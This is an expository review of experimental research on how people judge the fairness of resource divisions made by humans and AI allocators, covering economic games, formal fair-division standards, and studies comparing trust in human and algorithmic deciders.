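# How people judge AI agents that divide shared resources

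## The roles, the games and the measures

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model (LLM), that carries out tasks with little step-by-step instruction from a person. Some of those tasks involve dividing things that several people want, such as money, computing time, turns in a game or a shared pool of resources. People who see or receive such a division can call it unfair, turn down their share, vote for a different rule or stop cooperating. Economists and psychologists have studied these responses between humans since the early 1980s, mostly with short games played for small sums of real money, and much of the research on AI uses the same games with a program as one of the players. Few studies ask people to judge a language model that keeps part of a common resource for its own use, so most of the evidence comes from related cases. How well it applies depends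 on who did the judging, in which game, and what they gave up by judging as they did.

### Who divides, who receives, who judges

The allocator is the person or AI agent that decides how to divide a resource. A recipient gets a share of it. A bystander sees the division but does not get a share. A rater is anyone whose judgment a researcher records, so a rater can be a recipient or a bystander.

The example used throughout is an agent that controls 100 hours of time on a shared computing cluster. Three jobs are waiting: the agent's own and one each from two people, Ana and Ben. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) lists shared clusters among the standard problems of fair division, along with public housing and inheritances. A program has no use for computing time in the way that Ana has, so the agent's "own" job means one that its operator gave it, or one that it started in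 order to finish such a task. The beneficiary is the person or firm that ends up with the gain. Suppose also that Ana supplied 50% of the machines in the cluster, Ben 30% and the agent's operator 20%. Three divisions of the hours are worth comparing.

| Division | Agent's job | Ana's job | Ben's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33⅓ hours | 33⅓ hours | 33⅓ hours |
| By contribution | 20 hours | 50 hours | 30 hours |
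| Agent keeps 60 | 60 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |

The last row is a self-favouring allocation, meaning that it gives the allocator more than an agreed standard of fairness would, whichever of the other two rows is taken as the standard. But the label depends on which standard is used. Someone who thinks that hours should be divided in proportion to the machines supplied could also object to the equal division, because it gives the agent 13⅓ hours more than its operator's share of the machines would. If the operator had supplied 60% of the machines, 60 hours would be the agent's fair share by that standard. Ana has a reason to prefer the second row that Ben lacks, because it gives her almost 17 hours more than the equal division does and gives him about three fewer.

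Recipients can rate a division in more than one way. Han and colleagues compared LLMs with 150 people who each imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure. In one scenario, the whole treasure was worth $236 to the rater and their own bundle was worth $73, or about 31%. Some raters answered whether their share was acceptable, which directs attention to its size. Others chose whether to keep their bundle or swap it for another pirate's, which directs attention to what the others got. The researchers counted a refusal to swap as a judgment that the division was fair.

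The usual experiment gives bystanders money of their own and lets them spend it on punishment. In the version used in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, one player divided 10 points with another while an observer held 5 points, and each point the observer spent took three from the divider. If the divider keeps 9 points and gives 1, an observer who spends 2 keeps 3 and brings the divider down to 3, while the recipient still has 1. Researchers call this third-party punishment, which *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* defines as paying to punish a violator who has done the punisher no direct harm. An administrator who reads the cluster's log and files a complaint about the agent would be in roughly this position.

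Bystanders tend to punish less than victims do. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, participants could punish a player who had returned too little of the money someone had entrusted to him. They punished less often, and spent less on punishment, when the money had been someone else's than when it had been their own.

### Four games

In the **dictator game**, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. A player who cared only about money would give nothing, but people rarely do that. The recipient can't respond, so researchers who want a judgment of the split have to ask someone for it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to judge eleven ways of splitting £10. About half read that a person had made the decision, and the others read that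 the person had delegated it to an LLM. In the delegated version an LLM is the allocator, as in the cluster example, but the money it holds back goes to the human who delegated the choice.

The **ultimatum game** gives the second player, the responder, a veto. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game* (Gröndal, Ask and Winblad, 2024) used offers to split 100 Swedish kronor, about $10. Suppose the proposer offers 20 and proposes to keep 80. If the responder accepts, the split goes ahead. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, so the responder gives up 20 kronor to deny the proposer 80. Someone interested only in money would accept any offer above zero. *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier work in which most proposers offered 40 to 50% of the sum and responders tended to reject offers below 30%. Gröndal and colleagues put the rejection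 line at 40%. Rejections become more common as offers shrink, so there is no sharp threshold.

If Ana could veto the 60/20/20 division of the cluster and leave all 100 hours unused, she would give up her 20 hours to take 60 from the agent, but Ben would lose his 20 as well. She might then accept the division out of concern for Ben, a motive the two-player game leaves out.

In a **public goods game**, each player, rather than a single allocator, decides how much to put into a common fund. The fund grows by a fixed factor, and everyone gets an equal share of the result. Suppose four players have 20 units each and the factor is 1.6. If all four contribute everything, the fund grows from 80 to 128 and each player ends with 32. If one player keeps her 20 units while the others contribute theirs, the fund grows from 60 to 96 and each player receives 24, so she ends with 44 and the others with 24.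 Each unit contributed returns only 0.4 to its contributor, so a player always ends with more by keeping it, although the group does best when everyone contributes everything. People judge contributions in this game. In *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games*, for example, raters scored how socially appropriate it was to contribute 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 units.

The **common-pool resource game** adds a stock that the players can exhaust. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, built a version with an allocator. Each round, the allocator hands out units from a pool to four players, who keep some and return the rest. The returned units grow before they go back into the pool. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose returned units double, the pool holds 200 units and the allocator gives each player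 40. That leaves 40 in the pool. If three players return 25 each and one returns nothing, the 75 returned units become 150 and the next round starts with 190. The player who returned nothing keeps 40 units, while the others keep 15 each. If all four had returned nothing, the pool would have dropped to 40. In the actual study, the pool started at 200 units and was capped there, the growth factor was 1.4 and games ran for up to 40 rounds. The allocator takes no share for itself, so the game can show how people respond to a rule for dividing a common stock, but not how they respond to an allocator that takes some of it.

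### What each measure records

Here, penalising an allocator means responding to its division with a lower rating, a rejection, a vote against it or less cooperation. These responses often go together. In *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity* (Dunn, Evans and colleagues, 2012), 51 people responded to twenty offers in a £10 ultimatum game. They rejected low offers more often than equal ones, and afterwards rated the low offers as less fair and reported having felt angrier about them. The researchers collected the ratings last because they worried that asking earlier would change which offers people rejected.

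A fairness rating records the rater's own opinion, on a scale of 0 to 100 in that experiment. In the most common procedure for rating social appropriateness, which the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced, the rater marks each possible action on a four-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate. The rater earns a bonus for choosing the same answer as most other participants (Niszczota and Antoniou paid £0.50). The bonus rewards a good guess about the prevailing norm, whatever the rater privately thinks of it. Because the two ratings measure different things, *Brain stimulation reveals distinct motives underlying reciprocal punishment and reward* collected both on the same divisions.

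In the plain dictator game, the distinction matters little. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, ran six versions of the task with 1,228 Americans, who judged splits of $10. The equal split got the highest ratings. Ratings did not differ significantly whether he paid people to match the majority, asked them without a bonus what most people would say, or asked for their own view. Many participants had not followed the instructions (in the first of two experiments, only 44% could say afterwards what their payment had depended on), but the pattern held when he made them pass a comprehension check first. He cautions that private opinion and perceived norm are close in this game but may not be elsewhere. An agent that keeps computing time seems to be one of those other cases, because people have had little chance to learn what others think of it.

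Responders lose the offer if they reject it but lose nothing by rating it, and their ratings do not always predict their rejections. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2015) show this most clearly in *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes*. Their 32 participants received offers for dividing 50 yuan in the ordinary ultimatum game and in the impunity game, where a responder who rejected an offer lost her own part while the proposer kept his. Participants rated offers as less fair in the impunity game but rejected fewer of them, on average 10.3 of the 24 unfair offers, against 15.1 in the ultimatum game. People evidently reject an offer partly because of what the rejection does to the proposer, and when it does nothing, many of them accept offers they still consider unfair.

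People also reject or punish unfair divisions less when doing so costs them more. Participants in *Money talks* rejected 56% of unfair offers when the sums were small and 38% when they were larger. Tang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Strengths of social ties modulate brain computations for third-party punishment*, found that bystanders punished unfair dictators by an average of 8.32 when punishing was free and 6.15 when they paid for it themselves. In *Outraged AI* (2025), the odds that a human participant would punish an unfair split fell by more than half with each step up in cost, as scaled in the statistical model. A low rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that people find a division fair, since they may dislike it but find rejecting it too expensive.

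A high rejection rate is also ambiguous, because people can reject an offer to express anger. Gröndal and colleagues found that people who described themselves as prone to anger rejected more offers in the ultimatum game, which the study counted as aggression. However, the low offers they received came with insulting messages, so the experiment cannot separate anger at the split from anger at the insult.

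Votes and later cooperation suit games in which people live with a rule for some time. A vote records which allocation rule people would choose, and later cooperation records what they do under the rule they have. In the common-pool game, cooperation is measured by how much players return and how long the pool lasts. Koster and colleagues had 40 groups play under an equal division and another 40 under a division by what each player had returned in the previous round. (They call the second rule "proportional", but in fair-division theory proportionality means that each of n recipients gets at least 1/n of the total value by their own valuation.) With equal division, players could return nothing and still receive a full share, and only 5% of the games reached the last round with all four players active. With division by contribution, 60% of the games lasted to the end, but never with all four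 players active. Players who received little had little to return, so they then received even less. Neither result shows whether players thought the rule was fair, because a player who dropped out may have objected to the rule or may have had nothing left to give.

Jiménez-Buedo (2026), in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, argues more generally that researchers often use these games to measure social behavior without having settled what they measure. Different studies interpret the results as altruism, generosity or sensitivity to norms. She gives the example of the Machiguenga of Peru, who proposed less equal splits than Western participants and rejected fewer low offers. The anthropologist who ran those games attributed the difference to the Machiguenga's limited contact with markets and to how they understood the game. If players in two places understand a game differently,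 their rejection rates are hard to compare. She still thinks the games are useful for testing hypotheses. Given these doubts, comparisons within one experiment, where only the allocator changes from human to machine, are more reliable than comparisons of rejection rates between experiments.

### Judgments as training material

AI developers also collect human judgments to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two or more outputs that a language model has produced for the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which outputs people will prefer, and scores new outputs accordingly. The developers then repeatedly adjust the language model so that it produces outputs with high scores. If raters see the cluster agent's 60/20/20 plan beside an equal one and mostly pick the equal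 one, the reward model will learn to give plans like the first low scores, and training will push the agent away from them. Raters hired for this work are normally bystanders with no hours at stake, and they give up nothing by choosing, so their choices are more like fairness ratings than rejections in the ultimatum game. Koster and colleagues trained an allocator in two similar steps, first fitting neural networks to the behaviour of human players and then training the allocator on these simulated players. But they trained it to maximise the total that the players took home, and people's views of a division affected the training only through what they gave back.

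## Which divisions people accept as fair

Someone who objects to the 60/20/20 division of the cluster could be applying any of several standards, which can conflict. Researchers in fair division, a field between economics and computer science, have written most of these standards as formulas. Experimenters can therefore build a division that meets one standard and fails another, and ask people whether they accept it. These experiments differ considerably from the case of an AI agent that takes a share for itself. In the main ones, raters are recipients judging their own shares, and any divider keeps nothing.

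### The standards

In the formulas below, n people share a collection of goods M. Person i gets the bundle Aᵢ, which is worth vᵢ(Aᵢ) to her. The value of a bundle is the sum of the values of the goods in it.

| Standard | What it requires | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Each bundle is worth the same to its owner | vᵢ(Aᵢ) = vⱼ(Aⱼ) for all i and j |
| Division by contribution | Shares match what each person put in, cᵢ | i's fraction of the total = cᵢ / (c₁ + … + cₙ) |
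| Total benefit | The sum of everyone's values is as large as possible | maximise v₁(A₁) + … + vₙ(Aₙ) |
| Priority to the worst-off | The person who gets least gets as much as possible | maximise the smallest vᵢ(Aᵢ) |
| Proportionality | Each person gets at least 1/n of the total, by her own values | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n for all i |
| Envy-freeness | Nobody prefers another's bundle | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for all i and j |
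| Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) | Any envy would vanish if the envied bundle lost one good | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without g) for some good g in Aⱼ |
| Maximin share | Each person gets at least what she could secure by sorting the goods into n bundles and taking the worst one | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ the highest value that i's worst bundle can have, over all ways of sorting M into n bundles |

Equality, total benefit and priority to the worst-off require comparing how much different people benefit from their shares. The last four standards use only each person's own valuations. Envy-freeness is stricter than proportionality. If no bundle is worth more to Ana than her own, then hers is worth at least the average of all n bundles to her, which is 1/n of the total. But a proportional division can still leave envy, because someone who values their own bundle at more than 1/n of the total may value another person's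 bundle even more.

The two relaxed standards exist because some goods can't be split. If two people both want a single painting, one of them will get less than half of the value and envy the other, whatever the allocator does. An EF1 division always exists, and a division that gives everyone their maximin share usually does.

Cluster hours are easy to split, and an equal division is both proportional and envy-free. Division by contribution is neither, since Ben's 30 hours are less than a third and he would rather have Ana's 50. The 60/20/20 division also fails both standards. But if the scheduler offers the hours only as three fixed blocks of 60, 20 and 20, and the agent takes the large one, the division is EF1, because Ana would not envy the agent if its only block were removed. Ana also gets her maximin share of 20 hours, because however she sorts the three blocks into three bundles, the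 worst bundle holds at most 20. The division therefore passes both relaxed standards, and an agent that could choose the block sizes could make a division that favours itself pass them.

### One pirate's bundle

A recipient can check for herself whether she got at least a proportional share. In an example from Han and colleagues, four pirates divide goods worth 236, so a proportional share is 236/4 = 59. One pirate gets a trophy worth 43 and a jacket worth 30, for a total of 73, so she has more than a proportional share.

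To find her maximin share, she imagines sorting the ten goods into four piles so that the least valuable pile is worth as much to her as possible. The best she can do is the basketball and jacket (60), the stone bust and radio (63), the diamond and treasure map (58), and the trophy with three small items (55). Her maximin share is therefore 55, and she has more than that too.

She can't tell whether she would envy anyone, because she doesn't know who got the other eight goods, which are worth 163 to her in total. If the other pirates got bundles worth 62, 58 and 43 to her, she would envy nobody. If one pirate got the diamond, the radio and the stone bust, she would envy that pirate, because the bundle would be worth 101 to her. EF1 would still hold on her side, since the bundle without the diamond is worth only 63, but it would fail if that pirate also got the basketball. She could rule out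 envy without seeing the other bundles only if her own were worth at least 118, half of the total, because everything else together could not be worth more. She can't judge equality either, as she would need to know what the other bundles are worth to their owners.

In another example, the rater sees every bundle. She values her own at 58 out of a total of 241, and the others at 17, 73 and 93.

| Standard, from the rater's side | 73 out of 236, other bundles hidden | 58 out of 241, other bundles visible |
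|---|---|---|
| Proportional share | Met (59) | Missed (60.25) |
| Maximin share | Met (55) | Met (57) |
| Envy-freeness | Unknown | Missed |
| EF1 | Unknown | Met |

Both columns cover only one pirate. The whole division is proportional or envy-free only if every pirate's bundle meets that standard by that pirate's own values.

### What 150 raters accepted

The human answers come from *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), which recruited 150 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person received a flat $1 for answering ten questions, so their answers didn't affect their earnings. The researchers drew the value of each good at random between 1 and 50 and assigned 30 people to each of five versions of the task. The versions differed in whether people saw the other bundles, whether they saw what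 the bundles were worth to the other pirates, and whether they were asked "Do you find your share acceptable?" or offered a swap, where a refusal counted as "fair".

The researchers designed the divisions to keep the standards distinct. Their "maximin share" bundles were always worth less than the proportional share, and their EF1 divisions always left the rater envying someone. They also used a weaker standard called proportionality up to one good, which holds if adding one good from someone else's bundle would give the rater her proportional share.

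Over all the versions in which each kind of division appeared, Han and colleagues report that people judged 81% of envy-free divisions fair, 66% of proportional ones, 48% of those proportional up to one good, 46% of those that met only the maximin share and 39% of EF1 ones. The differences among the last three are not statistically significant. (Language models that answered the same questions ranked the standards in much the same order, but most accepted the weaker ones far less often.)

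These averages combine versions with very different results. The table shows the estimated probability, in percent, that a typical rater would judge each kind of division fair. These estimates differ somewhat from the raw percentages because the statistical model accounts for some raters being more likely than others to judge a division fair.

| What raters saw | Question | Envy-free | Proportional | Proportional up to one good | Maximin share | EF1 |
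|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own bundle only | Acceptable? | – | 94 | 88 | 87 | – |
| All bundles | Acceptable? | 94 | 98 | 91 | 82 | 64 |
| All bundles | Swap? | 95 | 44 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| All bundles and others' values | Acceptable? | 82 | 80 | 52 | 61 | 69 |
| All bundles and others' values | Swap? | 70 | 24 | 9 | 8 | 11 |

The raters who saw only their own bundle also judged some extreme ones. The model estimates acceptance at 98% for bundles worth at least half of the total and at 5% for bundles just short of the maximin share. Acceptance did not differ significantly between any of the larger sizes, so a rater with half of the treasure was hardly more likely to accept than one with slightly under a quarter. Acceptance dropped steeply below the maximin share, even though the small bundles were worth on average only about a tenth of the total less than the maximin ones. *Bridging Theory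 and Perception in Fair Division* takes this as a sign that the maximin share explains much of what people accept. I doubt that many raters sorted ten goods into four piles in their heads, and a simpler rule, such as "at least a fifth of the total", would probably fit the answers nearly as well.

 

Seeing the other bundles made little difference to whether raters found a division acceptable. Han and colleagues report higher acceptance among raters who saw every bundle, but that comparison covers all ten questions, and only the raters who saw just their own bundle were given deliberately small ones. For the three kinds of division that both groups judged, they found 80% acceptance with the other bundles hidden and 86% with them visible, a difference that could be due to chance.

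The wording of the question mattered far more. With all bundles visible, people judged 73% of divisions fair when asked whether their share was acceptable and 31% when asked whether they would swap. For envy-free divisions, the answers to the two questions agree if raters don't know the others' values, since nobody gains by swapping. The answers can differ when another bundle is worth more to the rater. The pirate with 58 can find her share acceptable and still take the bundle worth 93 if someone offers it. Requiring that people refuse to swap is therefore a much stricter test, and a willingness to swap may show only that the rater would like more. If one researcher asked Ana whether 20 hours was acceptable and another asked whether she would trade places with the agent, they could report opposite verdicts on the same division.

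Telling raters about the other pirates' values lowered acceptance from 58% to 47%. Under proportionality and envy-freeness, this should have had no effect, because both depend only on the rater's own values. In one question, the rater valued her own bundle at 34 and Pirate 1's at 50, and she learned that Pirate 1 valued his at 109. She may have objected to how much better off he was, which is closer to a concern for equality than to envy in the formal sense.

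Raters who knew the others' values took 72% of the opportunities for a swap that benefited only themselves, and 17% of the opportunities to help another pirate at their own expense. Both kinds of swap counted as a sign that the rater found her own bundle unfair, so generosity may explain part of the fall from 95% to 70% for envy-free divisions in the swap versions.

Hiding part of a division can make people less inclined to swap. In *Hide, Not Seek*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2022) ran an earlier pirate experiment with 360 people, who could earn a bonus by collecting valuable bundles. One group knew that some goods were hidden and might be in the other pirates' chests or lost at sea. Without the hidden goods, these divisions would have been envy-free. This group swapped less often than people who saw everything in EF1 divisions, even on questions where swapping would have benefited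 them. They also took longer and found the task harder. By the same logic, Ana might object less to her 20 hours if the cluster's log showed Ben's 20 but not the agent's 60.

### Choosing for other people

Because recipients have their own shares to think about, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) studied what people want when they have no share. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, they asked participants to act as a hotel manager who serves one drink to two guests. Participants saw how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks, as in this example.

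| | Drink 1 | Drink 2 | Drink 3 | Drink 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less happy guest | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Happier guest | 4 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 15 | 14 |

Drink 1 gives the two guests the most equal enjoyment, drink 2 is best for the less happy guest, drink 3 gives the largest total enjoyment, and drink 4 gives one guest the most enjoyment. Choosing drink 1 for its equality would leave both guests worse off than drink 2 would.

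Across five versions of the task, 173 people each made 20 such choices. The researchers measured how well the choices served each aim and compared them with the choices of simulated participants who chose at random. In the basic version, people's choices beat chance by 19.7 standard errors on priority to the worst-off, 11.2 on total benefit and 10.9 on equality. They did no better than chance at making one guest as happy as possible. The first three aims ranked in the same order when a robot was the manager and participants said which drink it should serve (16.7, 10.7 and 8.6).

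The aims overlap, because a drink that is good for the less happy guest often also leaves a small gap between the guests. Gates and colleagues therefore fitted a second model that assigns relative weights to the four aims. When they treated everyone's choices as those of a single person, priority to the worst-off got all of the weight in every version except the one where participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which. In that version, the weights were 0.52 for the worst-off and 0.48 for total benefit.

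The experiment distinguishes concern for equality from concern for whoever gets least, which dividing a fixed sum of money can't do. When 100 hours are divided among three jobs, the smallest share can't exceed 33⅓ hours, so both motives lead to an equal division. People who prefer equal splits in dictator games might therefore be concerned for whoever gets least. The difference would matter if the agent defended its 60 hours by arguing that its job makes better use of them. People who choose as these participants did would give that argument some weight, but they would first consider what Ana and Ben could do with 20 hours each.

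*The Fairness Fair* (Hosseini, 2024) summarises other experiments, by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe, in which people bargained over how to divide resources. Inequality aversion was the main factor in what they treated as fair, and envy-freeness was secondary. Bargainers deal with the people whose shares they are settling, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest that social pressure and concern for one's image could explain the preference for equal outcomes. A manager who serves a drink to two imaginary guests feels little social pressure or concern for their image.

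### Why verdicts and standards differ

Proportionality and envy-freeness treat all recipients alike and don't account for need, merit or past disadvantage. Ben could accept 30 hours under division by contribution because he supplied 30% of the machines, even though that division fails both standards. Ana supplied half the machines, so she could reject the equal division even though it meets both standards. The pirate and drink experiments can't show how often people reason this way because nobody in them had contributed or earned anything.

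People can also be content with their own share but object to the division as a whole. In an example from Hosseini, three people divide four goods, and each person values the full set at 30. They take turns choosing, and the first person picks again at the end. She finishes with two goods worth 16 to her, while the second person has one worth 8 and the third has one worth 11. The first person envies nobody, but she may still think it unfair that she has twice as many goods as anyone else. It is an open question whether people who envy no one would call the same division fair if they were bystanders. In the pirate experiments, only recipients were asked, and Han and colleagues list judgments by impartial observers as future work.

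In the same example, if the first and second person traded one good each, the second person's bundle would rise from 8 to 9 and nobody else would lose. Hosseini suggests that people might still prefer the original division because it came from taking turns. That is a conjecture, but there is some evidence that having a say in a division affects how fair people think it is. In an experiment he describes, people judged divisions from Spliddit, a website that computes fair allocations, to be fairer after they had been able to adjust them. In another, by Lee and Baykal (2017), about a third of the time participants found Spliddit's divisions less fair than those from a group discussion, even though Spliddit's were envy-free. Lee and Baykal attributed this to the algorithm taking no account of people's participation, their power over one another or their altruism.

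## Whether people hold an AI allocator to a different standard from a human one

Lee and Baykal's participants compared Spliddit's divisions with different ones that their group had worked out, so we can't tell from their verdicts whether people judge an algorithm more strictly than a person. Testing that requires showing people the same division and varying only who they believe made it. The simplest case is an AI that divides things among other people and keeps nothing, because nobody can object that it favored itself. The cluster's scheduler would be in this position if it had no job of its own and only had to split the 100 hours between Ana and Ben.

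### The same division from a person and from a program

Claure, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*, made this comparison with turns in a video game. They paired 232 American workers from Mechanical Turk to play a shared game of Tetris, in which players stack falling blocks without leaving gaps. Only one player controlled each block, and a message between blocks announced who would get the next one. Some pairs read that another online worker made these decisions and others read that an algorithm did, but an algorithm made all of them. It gave each player half of the blocks in some pairs, and gave one player nine of every ten blocks in the rest.

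After playing for at least five minutes, each person used five-point scales to rate how fair their share of the blocks was (distributive fairness) and how fair the allocator's way of deciding was (procedural fairness). They also rated how close they felt to the other player, from 1 to 7.

| Actual share of turns | Share the player thought they had | Fairness of share | Fairness of procedure | Closeness to other player | Points per turn |
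|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.5% | 2.81 | 2.80 | 2.73 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 55% | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.57 | 10.1 |
| 90% | 70.2% | 3.84 | 3.47 | 3.47 | 27.8 |

Players with a tenth of the turns found the division less fair than the others did. Whether they believed the allocator was a human or an AI made almost no difference. The AI was rated an estimated 0.06 points higher on the share and 0.15 higher on the procedure, and both differences could easily be due to chance. This makes a strong double standard unlikely, at least in a cooperative game where everyone earned a flat $4 and nobody lost money by waiting for a turn. A weak one is still possible, because an experiment of this size could miss a difference of a quarter of a point.

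One rating of the other player did seem to depend on the allocator: players with 90% of the turns rated their partner's dominance differently under an AI than under a human. Claure and colleagues report in their abstract that the partner seemed less dominant under the AI, but their regression implies the opposite. They suggest that people see a machine's choices as objective and so take a small share as a sign that the partner plays badly. That may be true, but this result is weak evidence for it because the direction of the effect is unclear.

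Teams with unequal turns scored 896 points on average, against 548 for teams with equal turns. The paper reports this gap as highly significant, but the regression coefficient behind the claim is 194 with a standard error of 175, which is far from significant. If the gap is real, unequal turns were better for the team's score, although players who got few turns disliked them.

Chugunova and Luhan (2022), in *Ruled by robots*, used real money to test for a double standard. They ran online sessions with 362 people from a University of Hamburg laboratory's participant pool. Participants earned tokens from a coin toss, from counting zeros in a grid and from solving a reasoning puzzle. For each type of token, a decider then chose whether to leave two participants' tokens as they were, split them equally or give them all to one person. The human deciders were other participants, who received a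 flat €10 and were told to decide fairly. The algorithm picked each option about as often as 506 survey respondents in the United Kingdom and Germany had. For example, if one participant had 100 tokens from counting zeros and the other had none, it left them alone with a probability of 76% and split them equally with a probability of 22%.

On seven-point scales, participants were 0.17 points more satisfied with a human's decisions than with an algorithm's and rated them 0.12 points fairer, after adjusting for what each decision gave them. Neither difference is significant at the 5% level. Some participants could choose their decider and had both a human and an algorithm over several rounds. Comparing each of these people's ratings of the two showed a preference for the human of 0.25 points in satisfaction, which is significant, and 0.24 in fairness, which falls just short. The abstract says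 that people judged the two equally fair, but the conclusion says that they judged the algorithm less fair. Even the larger differences are about 4% of the scale, and the Tetris experiment was too small to detect a gap of that size.

Consistency mattered much more. Participants rated decisions 1.38 points less fair when the decider redistributed the tokens they had earned by effort but not those from the coin toss, a combination that fits none of the usual principles of fairness. They were otherwise tolerant, and several commented that they could accept an equal split or no redistribution even when they would have chosen differently. They marked down inconsistent decisions by similar amounts whether a person or the algorithm had made them.

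But the algorithm violated that standard more often. It drew its decision for each type of token separately, and 12% of its decisions were inconsistent, compared with 5% of the human ones. The extra seven percentage points would have lowered its average fairness by about 0.1 points. Chugunova and Luhan conclude that a consistent algorithm would have outperformed the human deciders. That goes further than their results, since their regressions already adjust for inconsistency and the humans still come out slightly ahead.

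In some workplaces, people judge an algorithm to be fairer than a human manager. Chugunova and Luhan describe a field experiment by Bing Bai and colleagues (2020) in an Alibaba warehouse, where workers received lists of items to collect from either a computer terminal or a manager. Those who got their lists from the terminal thought them fairer, and picking efficiency rose by almost 20%. A study by Min Kyung Lee (2018) suggests why results differ. People judged human and algorithmic managers equally fair at mechanical tasks, but judged the algorithm less fair at tasks they thought needed human skills. Most people presumably see dividing up items to collect as mechanical, but they probably don't see deciding who deserves the proceeds of someone else's effort that way.

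### Whom people would choose

In the Hamburg sessions that offered a choice, participants picked the algorithm 63% of the time. By contrast, most people preferred a human in a hiring study by Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*. It described two companies to 118 people recruited online, one where an experienced personnel manager would decide whether to hire them and one where an AI program would. About 77% chose the manager. Yet participants on average rated the AI as more impartial, at +4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial). On a similar scale for which procedure gave them the better chance of getting the job, the average leaned towards the human by 2.68, and one participant explained that a machine "doesn’t take into account my charm".

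Two further experiments varied how a human decision-maker was likely to regard the applicant. The first, with 369 participants, covered hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans, and the second, with 318, covered a job interview.

| What participants read | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human decider is biased in your favour | 63% | 37% |
| Human decider is biased, direction unknown | 37% | 63% |
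| Human decider is biased against you | 19% | 81% |
| People in your industry respect you | 81% | 19% |
| People in your industry look down on you | 59% | 41% |

According to the abstract, the preference for humans reverses when people have human bias in mind. It did reverse in the first of these experiments, where participants read that the human had demographic preferences and the AI had none. In the second, the proportion who chose the AI doubled but stayed below half. Participants in that experiment weren't told that the interviewer was biased and had to infer it from their own low standing in the industry. They also felt less qualified than the participants whom others respected, so some may have chosen the AI for that reason rather than because they feared prejudice.

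Of these experiments, the company comparison most directly supports the claim that people see AI as impartial, because participants formed that opinion themselves from a neutral description. However, they were asked only whether the AI was more impartial than a manager. The experiment on biased deciders can't test the belief, because participants were told that the program ignored demographic factors. It shows how much people value impartiality when they can take it for granted, which depends on whom the human's bias would help. Over a third of participants chose the human even when they didn't know which way the bias went, and most did when it favoured them.

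Chugunova and Luhan tested whether a weaker threat of bias would matter. All participants first said whether they preferred a painting by Klee or one by Kandinsky, a standard way of creating artificial groups. In some sessions, the human decider and both recipients could see each other's choices, so a decider could favour someone with the same taste. The algorithm did not use these preferences. Participants chose the algorithm 63.3% of the time without this information and 63.9% of the time with it, and it hardly mattered whether they shared the decider's taste. The human deciders showed no sign of favouring their own group. People apparently turn to an algorithm when they are told that the human is prejudiced against them, but not when the human merely has the opportunity to be slightly prejudiced.

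If fear of bias doesn't explain the Hamburg majority, the choice must differ from a job application in some other way. The human decider in Hamburg was an anonymous student who saw only token counts, so participants couldn't use charm to influence the decision. The algorithm's description made it sound like a summary of what several hundred people thought fair. A job applicant may reasonably expect a manager to notice things that a program misses. These explanations are guesses, since no single experiment varied all of these features. The job applicants were also imagining a decision, while the Hamburg participants had money at stake.

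Participants who had earned more tokens than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human. They may have expected a person to appreciate what it had taken to earn the tokens. If so, they were wrong, because the human deciders divided all types of tokens more equally than the algorithm did.

All three papers date from 2022, and their experiments ran before ChatGPT was released that November. The Tetris players saw an icon representing an algorithm. The Hamburg participants read about a program that applies survey answers, and the job applicants read about one that uses large amounts of data to predict who is suitable. They probably pictured something like the software that screens applications or assigns rides to drivers, and few can have imagined an agent they could question about its reasons or try to charm.

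### Why the verdicts come apart

A majority in Hamburg wanted the algorithm to decide, but participants were then slightly less satisfied with its decisions than with a human's. The job applicants thought the AI was more impartial but still rejected it. These results are consistent because choosing a decider, being satisfied with a decision and finding it fair involve different considerations.

People choose a decider before they know the outcome, so their choice depends partly on how well they expect to do. Someone who expects to do well under a biased manager can recognise that the program is fairer and still avoid it. Satisfaction comes after the outcome, and in Hamburg it depended on how many tokens of each type a participant had gained or lost. Fairness ratings depended less on the size of those changes, though a net loss of tokens lowered them too, by 0.72 points.

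Satisfaction and fairness were closely correlated (0.77), but some participants distinguished between them. One who had gained from a redistribution wrote, "I do not feel this distribution is fair to Player B." People who could choose the decider rated the decisions no higher than people who couldn't, and getting the one they had asked for made no difference. Ana could therefore vote for an automatic scheduler, be annoyed when it gives her 40 hours and Ben 60, and still think the division was fair. Her vote would be weak evidence that she will accept the scheduler's divisions.

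Fairness of outcome and fairness of procedure are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. In the Tetris pairs with unequal turns, the same allocator used the same procedure for both players, but the player with fewer turns rated the procedure 2.80 and the player with more turns rated it 3.47.

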